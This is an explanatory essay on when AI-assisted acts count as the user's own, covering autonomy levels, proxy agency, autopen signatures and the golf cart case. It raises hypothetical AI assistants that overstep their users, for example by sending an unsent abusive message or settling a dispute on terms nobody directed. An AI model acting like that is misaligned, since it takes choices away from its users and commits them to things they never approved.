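# When AI Assistance Still Counts as the Human's Own Action

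## What the question is and how the terms are used

When someone uses an AI system to write a text, make a picture or move a robotic arm, people can disagree about whether that person did it or only had it done. They disagree about attribution, which means treating a particular person as the one who did an act. An act is someone's own action when others attribute it to them, and not merely when that person benefits from it or is liable for it. A householder who hires a decorator benefits from the painted wall, and may be liable if paint drips on a neighbour's car, but did not paint the wall. AI systems make this distinction harder to apply because the same program can take dictation or conduct a whole correspondence.

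Take a customer whose new washing machine has flooded her kitchen and who wants to send the shop a letter of complaint. She could do it in at least five ways:

- She types the letter by hand.
- She dictates it, and speech-recognition software turns her words into text.
- She types a draft and has a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which produces text on request) polish it.
- She gives the model one line, "complain to the shop about the washing machine and ask for a refund", then reads the draft and approves it.
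- She tells an AI agent to sort the problem out and goes to bed. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal that someone has given it. Overnight it finds the receipt in her email, composes a letter and sends it.

Nobody would doubt that she wrote the typed letter, and few would doubt that she wrote the dictated one, since a manager who dictated to a typist still counted as the writer. Whether she wrote the polished letter probably depends on how much of her draft survived. She wrote it if the model corrected the spelling and softened one angry sentence, but that is less clear if the model dropped her main grievance and led with a point of consumer law she had never heard of. After the one-line letter, she could truthfully tell a friend "I wrote to the shop", but "I wrote that letter" would be a stretch. After the overnight letter, even "I wrote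 to the shop" sounds wrong, because she may not know the next morning that a letter exists.

The question "did she write it?" is hard to answer partly because it can mean four different things. Someone asking it may want to know who did it (attribution), who must answer for it and may have to take blame or pay (responsibility), whose ability or effort the achievement shows (credit), or who holds legal rights in the result, such as the copyright.

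These questions can have different answers for the same letter. Suppose the model, working from her one line, made up an accusation that the shop's manager knowingly sells faulty machines, and wrote the letter so well that a newspaper wants to reprint it. Sending it was her own action, but it is hard to say that she composed the accusation. She will probably still have to answer for it, because she read the draft and sent it. The elegance of the prose shows little about her ability, so she deserves little credit for it. In the United States, she would probably hold no copyright in the model's wording. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that "the mere provision of prompts" does not earn protection.

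The law can also settle some of these questions and leave the others open. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recommend this approach in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. Where reasonable record-keeping cannot separate the person's contributions from the machine's, they would have the law treat the two as equivalent, give copyright to the human who directed the work, and handle harm through strict or no-fault liability. These rules would establish who owns the work and who pays for harm, but not who did it. Philosophers also worry about the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap" in which a machine does harm and no person seems a fair target for blame.

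### Goal, means and execution

We can divide a task into its goal (what to achieve), its means (how to achieve it) and its execution (carrying it out). A person may leave any of these to a machine.

The customer who types her own letter supplies the goal, the means and the execution. If she dictates it, the software does part of the execution by turning sounds into letters, but it doesn't influence which words she uses. If a model polishes her draft, it also supplies some of the means, because a letter persuades through the choice and order of its words. If the model writes the letter from a one-line request, it supplies nearly all the means, and she keeps the goal, a veto and perhaps the final click. With the overnight agent, she keeps only the goal.

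Mukherjee and Chang describe research agents in much the same way. The agent judges which sources are credible, weighs conflicting information and decides how to structure the report, while the user decides what the research is for and how to use its results.

But the line between goal and means depends on how one describes the task. If the customer's goal was to get her money back, the agent chose the means when it wrote a letter instead of asking her bank to reverse the payment. If her goal was to send the shop a letter asking for a refund, the agent chose little more than the wording. Mukherjee and Chang describe a case where the line moves during the work. A user asks for a report on climate policy, and the agent, based on its reading of recent scholarship, shifts the focus from the costs of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. The broad goal is still the user's,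 but the narrower aim is the agent's. A user could go further and give an agent standing permission to look after her household's affairs, so that it complains about the washing machine before she has noticed a fault. Her goal would then be so general that it would hardly specify this letter.

Mukherjee and Chang also doubt that anyone can always tell the user's contributions from the agent's. Over a long exchange, the agent adapts to the user's preferences and the user's thinking adapts to the agent's output, so an idea in the final report may be equally attributable to either. This seems right for weeks of back-and-forth, but it is much less of a problem when a customer typed one line or was asleep while the agent worked.

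### Five roles for the user

Researchers who study AI agents have a finer scale for how much a user takes part. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to run without its user's involvement. They name each of five levels after the role left to the user. To compare the levels, they run the same request through all five with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

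| User's role | How the research request proceeds | What the user can do | Example system (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and finds the reports and data; the agent offers search terms, summaries and code | Call on the agent, and accept or refuse each suggestion | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads and summarises while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | Change the agent's work or take it over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
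| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, possibly without any way to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | The agent picks its own sources and datasets, and stops only for a password or to confirm the format of the report | Supply what is missing, and approve or reject consequential steps | Devin, a software-engineering agent |
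| Observer | The agent turns the request into a finished report alone | Read the activity log and switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a system for automated research |

The product called Operator belongs at the collaborator level, despite its name. The typed letter falls outside this scale because it involves no agent, and dictation software barely counts as an agent. A customer who has a model polish her draft is an operator. With the one-line letter she is an approver, though if the program lets her edit the draft freely, she has a collaborator's powers whether or not she uses them. With the overnight letter she is an observer, though she is asleep at the time.

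The scale measures an agent's autonomy, not its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

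A more serious limit for attribution is that the scale describes a system's design, not what a given user did with it. Two customers can use the same drafting program, and one may rewrite half the letter while the other clicks "approve" without reading it. Feng and colleagues recognize this problem and list, as an open question about the approver's role, how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping". They also propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Such a certificate could usefully show that a user had the chance to intervene, but not whether she did so.

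Their proposed way of measuring autonomy raises a further difficulty. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user, and an agent that reaches a chosen pass mark is placed at the observer level. If it falls short, a stand-by user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting steps and later by giving advice, and the agent's level depends on the kind of help it needs to pass. An agent that pauses because its developers built it to ask and one that pauses because the task is beyond it could both be placed at the consultant level, even though only in the first case did someone decide that the user should have a say.

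A level of autonomy also doesn't settle who is liable. Feng and colleagues treat accountability as one reason for choosing a level. They favour the operator's role for high-stakes work where a user's absence could have legal consequences, and for people trying to build a skill. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2024) addresses liability more directly by proposing an autonomy scale for AI agents, modelled on the rules for self-driving vehicles, to help lawyers decide who is liable.

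### Three criteria and where they come from

Judges and officials had to decide which aids a person may use, and the consequences of using them, long before AI agents existed. Three criteria emerge from their decisions, but no court has combined them into one test.

Many of the decisions concern an accommodation, which is a change to the usual rules or conditions so that a disabled person can take part (British law calls it a "reasonable adjustment"). The definition used by the EEOC, the US agency that handles workplace discrimination, includes any change "in the way things are customarily done" that gives a disabled person equal opportunity in employment. The Americans with Disabilities Act is a 1990 federal law that forbids discrimination against disabled people in employment, public services and businesses open to the public. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, founded in 1984, is an independent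 body in Lausanne whose arbitrators settle sports disputes by issuing awards. According to the court's own account in *Sports disputes*, these awards have the same value as a national court's judgment.

Necessity means that the person could not take part without the aid, not just that taking part would be harder. The criterion comes from the US Code's *Prohibition of discrimination by public accommodations*, which requires a business to make reasonable changes to its policies when disabled people need them for access, unless it can show that the changes would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. In the leading case, *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001), the US Supreme Court let a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder ride in a cart and distinguished him from players who find walking merely "uncomfortable or difficult".

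An aid meets the advantage criterion if it makes the person perform better than a stated baseline, which is the performance chosen for comparison. The US Supreme Court also relied on this criterion, accepting that even a minor rule change could alter a competition if it gave a disabled player an edge over the others. The most explicit version comes from disputes over running blades in athletics. In *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport considered a rule that prohibited mechanical aids unless the athlete could show that the aid gave no "overall competitive advantage over an athlete not using such aid". Anyone applying such a rule must first decide which athlete to use for comparison.

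Authorship is the criterion that the choices that matter in the setting come from the person, not the aid. It has separate origins in copyright and in a dispute about facilitated communication. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only if a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements", but accepts that an author may use AI for assistance. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who points to letters. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) concluded from decades of controlled studies that the helper authors the messages (*Facilitated Communication*, 2018), and the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) reports the same finding in *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*.

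Legislators, judges and officials developed these criteria mainly to decide who may take part in something or who holds rights in it. Using them to decide whose act something is requires a further argument, and there are reasons to doubt it. If two people dictate the same letter, one because she cannot use her hands and the other because she is mopping the floor, only the first needs the software, yet each seems to have composed her letter to the same degree. A spelling checker gives its user an advantage over writing unaided, but the letter is still hers. Necessity and advantage may be more relevant in contests and exams, where the rules partly define what counts as doing the task at all.

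Authorship looks closer to attribution. ASHA's position, for instance, is that nobody should treat the messages as the disabled person's own communication. But authorship in copyright law has a narrower purpose. Mukherjee and Chang report the Copyright Office's reasoning that prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not cover, rather than protectable expression. The customer with her one-line prompt decided to complain, chose the shop and the demand, and approved the result. She may not have authored any protectable sentences, but it would still be odd to say that she had not complained.

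## Acting through a tool, an assistant or an agent

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen. Much of the modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man works the handle of a pump. He moves his arm, pumps water, fills a house's cistern and, because someone has poisoned the source, poisons the people who live there. Anscombe counted this as one action with four descriptions. If the man doesn't know about the poison, he pumps intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally. Philosophers therefore say that an act is intentional "under a description".

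In "Agency" (1971), Donald Davidson used this idea to argue that a person is the agent of an event if she did it intentionally under at least one true description. Suppose a man tips out his cup, thinking it holds tea, and spills coffee. He didn't mean to spill coffee, but he meant to spill what was in the cup, so the spill was his act. If someone jogs his elbow instead, he didn't mean to spill it under any description, and the spill just happened to him. Now suppose the customer with the flooded kitchen dictates her letter and doesn't notice that the software has typed "value" for "valve". By the same test, sending a letter with a mistake in it was still her act, because she meant to send that letter.

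In "Action and Responsibility" (1965), Joel Feinberg gave the name "accordion effect" to the way we can describe an act narrowly, as a bodily movement, or broadly, to include its consequences. In an example of Davidson's, someone moves a finger, flips a switch, turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. She did all of these things. The user of an AI agent also moves her fingers and sets off a long series of effects, so it can seem that her act includes everything the agent did.

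But the accordion effect has limits. Some verbs require you to do the act yourself, with no other agent in between. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you, though you may have caused the buttering. Another person's free choice also tends to stop the effect, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued about legal causes in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If the customer grumbles to her brother about the flood and he decides to write to the shop, her grumbling led to the letter, but she did not write it. An AI system that selects words and steps is harder to classify than a light switch, which makes no such decision.

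Causing the result one wants is not enough for action either. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused what he desired, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, and Davidson doubted that anyone could give a general account of the right kind of causation.

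A case like the climber's could plausibly arise with an AI assistant. Suppose the customer has typed an abusive message to the shop and is still deciding whether to send it. An assistant that has learned her habits predicts that she will, and sends it. Her anger caused the message to be sent, and part of her wanted it sent, but she did not send it. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) uses "intercepts" to describe how generative AI increasingly anticipates its users' initiatives. An assistant that does this well could satisfy many of its user's wishes without the user having acted on any of them.

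In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is someone's action if she guides it while it is going on, and that philosophers who look only at its causes miss this. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding it as long as he is ready and able to intervene effectively. In dictation, the customer watches the words appear and could correct any of them, so the typing is under her guidance even if she corrects nothing. The overnight agent's work is not under her guidance, because she is asleep and can't intervene.

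### Acting through another person

People acted through one another long before they could act through machines. In what Ludwig calls proxy agency, one person's action counts, under the right conditions, as something another person or group has done. When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced it. This works because the company authorised her and her message, and the audience accepts the arrangement.

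Authorisation is central to Ludwig's account. A court-appointed guardian may sell a child's shares in the child's name, but we don't say that the child sold them, because the child authorised nobody. When a homeowner gives someone a power of attorney (legal authority to act for her) to complete a house sale, we say that she sold the house. Even then, she and her proxy do different things. As Ludwig puts it, "He signs the documents, but I sell the house." Some verbs apply only to the proxy. Police officers make arrests on behalf of the citizens who authorise them, but only the officer arrests the suspect.

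Courts went further with signatures, and treated the signing itself as the act of the person whose name was on the document. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), traced the rule through four centuries of cases. In 1701, for example, an English chief justice held that a man could tell someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, and that the law would treat the endorsement as his own act.

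The most useful case for attribution is *Kime v. Brooks* (1848), because the North Carolina court distinguished two ways of signing for someone. If you sign another person's name in his presence and at his direction, the court held, the signing is his act, "as if done exclusively in his own person". If you follow the same direction when he is out of the room, the signing is only an act done by his authority. The absent man has to trust his helper to do what he told her, and then trust her report that she did. The court's distinction is close to the one between a person's own action and an act done for him, and its reason resembles Frankfurt's, since a person who is present can see what is happening and stop it.

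Attorney General William Wirt reasoned similarly in 1824, when illness had left the Secretary of the Treasury unable to write his name. Wirt advised that the Secretary could use a stamp, or have someone apply it in his presence. He assumed that the Secretary could still see what was going on, so that nobody could pass one paper off as another. He remarked that the public should not lose an able officer because of a bad right hand. The disability was a good reason to allow the stamp, but Wirt's rule let the Secretary choose how to sign even when he was well, so a stamped signature did not depend on the disability to count as his own.

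Later officials relied on specific instructions instead of presence. In 1917, the acting attorney general let the government's printers engrave the Farm Loan Commissioner's signature on bonds, provided that the commissioner identified the bonds and that the signature was "his own conscious and deliberate act". In 1954, a Justice Department lawyer saw no objection to a machine signing the commissions of US marshals. As a precaution, he recommended that the president first sign a memorandum listing each marshal by name.

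Relying on these precedents, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2005 that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to put his signature on it, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature in ink. The president need not be in the room if he has specifically authorised the signing, but he may not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The office quoted an attorney general of 1855 who called that decision "a personal act of the President, like the vote of a Senator".

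### The autopen dispute

Barack Obama became the first president to have an autopen sign a bill when he extended the Patriot Act in 2011, according to Axios' *What to know about autopen, which Trump claims nullifies Biden pardons* (2025). In March 2025, President Donald Trump claimed pardons issued by his predecessor, Joe Biden, were void because an autopen had signed them.

The use of an autopen is, by itself, a weak objection to Biden's pardons. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explained that the Constitution doesn't require a signature on a pardon, and that a federal appeals court doesn't even require a pardon to be in writing. The more serious complaint is that Biden may not have made the decisions. The Daily Signal's *Biden Autopen Actions ‘Non-Delegable’ and ‘Invalid,’ Legal Analysis Finds* reports the argument of a group called the Oversight Project that a president cannot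 delegate clemency and that Biden's mental state raises doubts about who exercised it. Biden has replied that he granted all the end-of-term pardons and commutations orally. PolitiFact reports that he told the New York Times, "I made every decision," and said staff used the autopen because there were so many people on the list.

So both sides could accept the 2005 opinion's distinction and still disagree about what happened. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's team wanted him to sign pardons by hand, not autopen* (2025) describes a February 2021 memo in which Biden's staff recommended that he sign clemency documents by hand, advice he stopped following near the end of his term. Handwritten signatures would have been better evidence that he had seen each document, but their absence doesn't show that someone else made the decisions.

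The dispute remains unresolved. In December 2025, when Trump was vowing to cancel the pardons, legal experts told Poynter (2025) that he would need a formal process, not a social media post. The government would have to re-arrest or prosecute people, who could then sue. In March 2026, the Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides* (2026) relayed several reports that the Justice Department had ended its inquiry. The next day Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney whose office had taken it over, said that she could not comment on "ongoing investigations". Fox 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026) took this as a sign that the inquiry was still open. Sources told CNN (2026) that there had been little activity for months. No court appears to have ruled on whether the pardons stand. Trump continues to raise the matter.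 Political Wire's *Trump Shows Xi Biden’s Autopen ‘Portrait’* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he showed the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the "portrait" of an autopen that he displays in the White House as a likeness of Biden.

The case is harder when a president approves a criterion, such as "everyone serving more than ten years for this offence", and leaves his staff to work out who meets it. He has not decided about any particular prisoner. If the criterion is mechanical, the staff only look up names, but if they must judge who has "shown remorse", they make some of the choices themselves. This is true whether a pen, an autopen or a language model then produces the documents.

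### The argument from human assistants

The signature cases suggest a simple argument that what an AI system does can be its user's own action:

1. When a human assistant does something exactly as directed, the act is the director's own.
2. An AI system can follow directions as exactly as a human assistant can.
3. Nothing else about the human assistant matters to whose act it is.

Therefore, when an AI system does something exactly as its user directed, the act is the user's own.

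The claim about human assistants is true of signing, and probably of dictating a letter or placing a bet, but it is false of buttering bread, running a marathon or sitting an exam, where the person has to use her own body or show her own skill. A senator cannot send an assistant to cast her vote, however exact the instructions. Court rulings may also give the argument less support than it needs, because a judge who treats a signature "as if" the man had made it himself may only mean that it has the same legal effect. *Kime v. Brooks* is better support, because there the court used the same legal tradition to separate a man's personal act from an act done by his authority. But the court asked whether he was present, and so able to check, and did not accept exactness alone as enough.

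The argument therefore needs a narrower conclusion, perhaps that an act done exactly as someone directs is her own if it is the kind of act one can do by direction and she can know that her directions are being followed. This still covers much of what people ask AI systems to do.

An autopen can follow directions more exactly than a person can, and speech-recognition software comes close to a person's exactness. Language models are less predictable, and some agents exceed their instructions, a problem the law addresses separately. The larger difficulty is that most instructions leave a good deal open. "Type this letter and correct the spelling" leaves almost nothing to decide, but "make it sound firmer" leaves the assistant to decide which sentences to change and how. Neither a human typist nor a language model can follow the second instruction exactly, because it doesn't specify enough,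 so this difficulty doesn't count against machines in particular.

Designers of AI assistants often aim for something looser. Schiller and colleagues quote a definition by Gabriel and others (2024) on which an assistant should act "in line with the user's expectations", meaning that it avoids strategies the user would think improbable. They take this to mean that the user would recognise the assistant's actions as ones she would or could have taken herself. An assistant could meet that standard without any direction from its user. Similarly, a brother who knows the customer well could write just the letter she would have written, but he would still be its author.

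Most objections to the argument concern its claim that nothing else about the human assistant matters. A typist can refuse to type a libel that her manager dictates, and if she types it, she may have to answer for her part. An AI system may also decline, since developers train many models to turn down some requests, but nobody can blame it or hold it liable. On this view, the comparison fails because a person who acts through a human assistant relies on someone else who shares in the act.

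This objection seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. The typist's power to refuse is a reason to think the typing is partly *her* act. A pen cannot refuse, which is one reason nobody credits it with the signature. If an AI system is less able than a typist to refuse or to answer for what it does, it is more like the pen, and there is less reason to treat the act as partly the system's. Schiller and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, "does not occupy a position" of its own, and exists as an assistant only in relation to its user's situation. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous and undated draft, summarises supporting experimental evidence from a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, in which machines carried out fully unethical instructions more readily than human delegates did.

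But human refusal is also a safeguard, and someone whose assistant never objects loses a chance to reconsider. More importantly for attribution, the reply works only while the system is like a pen. Schiller and colleagues also note that generative AI's output tends toward an average that rarely reflects the particular person who prompted it, and a pen adds no such tendency. If a model's training determines what the letter argues, calling the model a tool doesn't make those arguments the customer's.

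We also can't always call the system a proxy. In Ludwig's account, a proxy is an agent who accepts a role and uses her own agency in filling it. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) likewise treats a proxy action as an intentional collective act to which both parties contribute, and examines when each is responsible for that contribution. It is doubtful that present-day AI systems accept roles in Ludwig's sense. So a system that chooses the means is more than a simple tool, but may not qualify as a proxy.

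### From "sign here" to "settle this dispute for me"

The argument from human assistants no longer applies when the user gives only a goal. If the customer tells her AI agent to "sign here", with the refund agreement on the screen in front of her, the agent adds her name and has nothing left to choose. If she instead tells it to "settle this dispute for me", by morning it might have accepted £200, agreed that she will not post a bad review, and apologised for the tone of an earlier message.

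The customer may be bound by all of this, but "exactly as directed" no longer describes what happened, because she gave no directions about the money, the review or the apology. Ludwig gives the example of authorising someone to invest his money as she thinks best. He counts as buying and selling shares, and he intentionally handles his investments through the investor, but he does not intentionally buy the particular shares she picks. Likewise, in Anscombe's terms, what the customer did was intentional under the description "having the dispute settled", but not under more specific descriptions such as "promising silence" or "apologising".

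She arguably adopted the settlement when she read it the next morning and did nothing. There is some legal support for this in Wirt, who wrote that adopting and acknowledging a signature "makes it a man's own", even though another person wrote it. Adoption can make an agreement hers from then on, and a customer who reads the terms carefully and accepts them has made a real choice, though she isn't the person who thought of them. Similarly, by reading the apology and letting it stand, she has apologised in a weak sense, but she didn't write the apology.

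She would have more control if she followed each message as it was sent and could stop the agent before it committed her to anything. She would then resemble Frankfurt's coasting driver, except that the agent chooses every offer, while gravity does not choose the car's route. A manager who sits silently beside a saleswoman, ready to interrupt, controls the negotiation to some degree, but we would still say that the saleswoman negotiated. Being ready to intervene seems to make a movement one's own when nothing else is selecting the movements. When something else is selecting them, being ready to intervene gives a person a veto. How much control the veto gives her depends on how well she understands what she is vetoing, which is a large part of the debate about meaningful human control.

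People may also be tempted to keep their instructions vague. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* summarises experiments in which participants were more willing to bring about dishonest results through a machine when they could set it a high-level goal. A vague instruction leaves the user less involved in the details, and perhaps makes it easier for her to feel that the dishonesty was not quite hers. If attribution depended only on what she specified, she could avoid having a dishonest act attributed to her by leaving it unspecified. This is one reason to keep attribution separate from responsibility, since she may have to answer for a dishonest act even if she took care not to perform it herself.

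### The aid as part of the agent

The argument so far has treated the AI system as separate from its user. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this kind of separation in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. It matters that Otto always carries the notebook, can easily consult it, trusts it automatically and wrote the entries because he had accepted them.

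If they are right, Otto himself remembers when he consults his notebook, and he is no more delegating the task than Inga is when she uses her brain. Clark has since applied the idea to AI in "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025). He argued that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that generative AI continues this history, although people will need to learn when to trust its output. On this view, a writer who has worked with a personalised model for years might truthfully call a paragraph her own even though the model suggested most of it. Nobody would need to ask whether she had directed the model exactly, because it would not be a second party.

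I think the extended mind view gives less support to AI users than it first seems to. Otto's notebook contains what Otto put in it, but a language model produces sentences its user has never seen. It therefore fails the condition that the user accepted the contents earlier, which is the condition that ties the contents to the person. (Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether that condition was necessary.) Automatic trust, which makes the notebook more like memory, is also undesirable here, because a customer who automatically trusts whatever letter the model drafts is the most likely to approve an accusation she never meant to make. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* develops this worry into a theory that when a personalised system's choices feel like a user's own, she may fail to notice that they need checking. The draft paper's central predictions have not been tested, but an act can feel like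 one's own even if one hasn't examined it.

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, take a more cautious position. They discuss "AI-extenders", devices that use AI to perform a substantial part of their user's thinking, such as a navigation app for a taxi driver who could barely find her way without it. They distinguish whether a device is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of her as an agent. For the second question, they consider how the device affects three capacities: making free choices, deliberating about moral reasons, and being motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

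Telakivi and colleagues test this on two imaginary users. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his conduct in situations where he previously wasn't. Reko is a busy father who gets an app to plan his days and suggest replies to his messages. After a while the app is in effect making his decisions, and he feels that he is no longer in charge. They say that the helmet helps create Riku as the agent who acts, but that the app suppresses Reko as an agent. What Riku does with the helmet is therefore his own action, while it is doubtful that Reko's replies are his.

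Critics could object that this view treats a device as part of the person when it works well and as outside interference when it works badly, which would let users take credit for the benefits while denying responsibility for the harm. Telakivi and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it. They argue that moral agency consists of certain capacities, so whatever helps make up those capacities belongs to the agent, and whatever undermines them does not. This answers the objection in principle, because if a helmet that worked well helped Riku to be deliberately cruel, the cruelty would be his. The distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Reko's app presumably strengthened his planning for some weeks before it took over, and it is unclear on their account when his replies stopped being his own.

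Their account also does not extend to the agent that works overnight. Telakivi and colleagues follow earlier writers in defining an extender as a non-autonomous part of a larger whole, and they contrast it with autonomous systems such as a delivery robot. The taxi driver and her app may form a single agent with better navigation skills, but the sleeping customer and the system negotiating with the shop do not. Whether the settlement is her own action therefore depends on what she told the system to do, as it would with a human assistant.

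## Necessity and the golf cart case

Riku's helmet gave him an ability he lacked, while Reko's app took over planning he could already do. Judges make a similar distinction when they ask whether a disabled person needs an aid. The best-known American example is the golf cart case, *PGA Tour v. Martin*, which the US Supreme Court decided in May 2001. The PGA Tour, which runs professional golf tournaments, had refused to let Casey Martin ride a cart between shots.

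Martin was born with Klippel-Trenaunay-Weber syndrome, a circulatory disorder that kept blood from draining properly out of his right leg. He won 17 junior events in Oregon before he was 15 and played on the Stanford University team that won the national college championship in 1994. He turned down carts even when he was in extreme pain, but the disease was progressive, and late in college he became unable to walk an 18-hole course. Walking caused him severe pain and could have led to bleeding, blood clots or a fracture so bad that he would lose the leg.

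After turning professional, Martin entered the Tour's qualifying competition, open to anyone with $3,000 and two letters of recommendation. Players could ride in the first two stages but had to walk in the third. Martin got through the first two, asked to keep using a cart and sent detailed medical records. The Tour refused to review them. He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and a trial judge ordered the Tour to let him ride. An appeals court upheld the order. The next day another appeals court ruled against Ford Olinger, a disabled golfer who had made the same request, reasoning that walking tested the players' stamina. The Supreme Court agreed to resolve the conflict.

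### How the Court decided

The Tour first argued that the relevant part of the Act protects only a business's customers, and that a professional golfer is one of the entertainers. Seven of the nine justices replied that players who pay $3,000 for a chance to compete are customers too. Under the Act's test, a change must be reasonable, necessary and not a fundamental alteration. The Tour accepted that a cart was reasonable and that Martin needed one, so the justices still had to decide whether it would fundamentally alter the tournaments.

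Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, explained that this could happen in two ways. A change might affect such an essential aspect of golf that it would be unacceptable even if it applied to everyone, as doubling the width of the hole might be. Or a smaller change might give a disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access to the competition.

Stevens found that walking was not essential. He called "shot-making" the essence of the game, meaning the use of clubs to get a ball into a hole in as few strokes as possible, as golfers have done since the first recorded rules of 1744. The general Rules of Golf did not forbid carts. The walking requirement came from the Tour's own conditions, and the Tour made exceptions to it, such as for players over 50 and on courses with long distances between holes. The Department of Justice, in its *PGA Tour v. Martin* brief, pointed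 out that there were also exceptions for lost balls, and that no written rule supported the claim that competitive golf was meant to measure walking endurance. In contests and exams generally, the essential skill is the ability that the event exists to test, and here that skill was shot-making.

The Tour replied that walking tires players and that a tired player may lose a stroke. The golf champions Arnold Palmer and Jack Nicklaus testified that fatigue matters, but neither gave an opinion on whether a cart would give Martin an advantage. A fatigue expert calculated that walking the course, about five miles, uses roughly 500 calories, which the trial judge noted was less than a Big Mac. Players also spread this effort over five hours, with plenty of rests. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk more than a mile each round to get to his ball and back. The trial judge found that this tired him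 more than walking the whole course tired his able-bodied rivals, and the Tour did not contest this finding on appeal. Stevens concluded that if the rule was meant to tire players, letting Martin ride did not undermine that purpose.

The calorie figure suggests that the walking rule made little difference to anyone. The finding about Martin's fatigue supports the narrower conclusion that he gained no unfair advantage, even if walking does affect scores. The fatigue finding is probably more important, but it assumes that tiredness from pain affects a golfer's play much as tiredness from exercise does.

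### What "necessary" means

Stevens contrasted Martin with players whose conditions make walking the course "uncomfortable or difficult, but not beyond their capacity". For them, he wrote, a cart might be reasonable but not necessary. The strict version of the necessity criterion comes from this contrast. However, the Tour had conceded that Martin needed the cart, so the Court did not have to decide what "necessary" meant. The contrast is therefore a dictum, a passing remark that later courts do not have to follow.

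In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World Company*, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski (2012) did not follow the Supreme Court's remark. Tina Baughman had a form of muscular dystrophy that made it hard for her to walk or stand up from a chair. She wanted to visit Disneyland on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that people ride standing up. Disney allowed wheelchairs and motorised scooters but not Segways. It relied on the remark to argue that an aid is necessary only if the person can't do without it. Baughman had said in earlier lawsuits that she relied on a wheelchair or scooter, so the appeals court assumed she could use one at Disneyland.

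Baughman won the appeal anyway. Kozinski pointed out that a paraplegic can enter a courthouse by dragging himself up the steps, so on Disney's reading of the Act, no courthouse would need a ramp. He took the Act's promise of "full and equal enjoyment" to mean that a business must take reasonable steps to give disabled people an experience like everyone else's. Disney had not disputed that getting in and out of a scooter all day would be painful for Baughman. The court left open whether Disney could exclude Segways for safety reasons.

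Kozinski's reading seems better as a rule about access, because people should not have to crawl into buildings. The strict reading is more promising for attribution, since it limits "necessary" to aids for things the person cannot do at all. If the word also covers aids that make a task less painful or tiring, we learn much less about what an aid did for someone from the fact that she needed it.

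### Whether a game has essential rules

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought that the Court should never have asked which rules of golf are essential, and he mocked the idea that Congress had given federal judges the solemn duty "to decide What Is Golf". He argued that "essential" means necessary for achieving some object, and a game has no object except amusement. Nobody could show that a basketball hoop must be ten feet high or that a golf course must have eighteen holes. Those numbers rest only on tradition and the authority of whoever runs the sport. If the Tour wants to offer a game in which everyone walks, then walking is part of that game. Scalia compared this to a shop, which may sell shoes only in pairs even though a customer with one leg would prefer to buy a single shoe.

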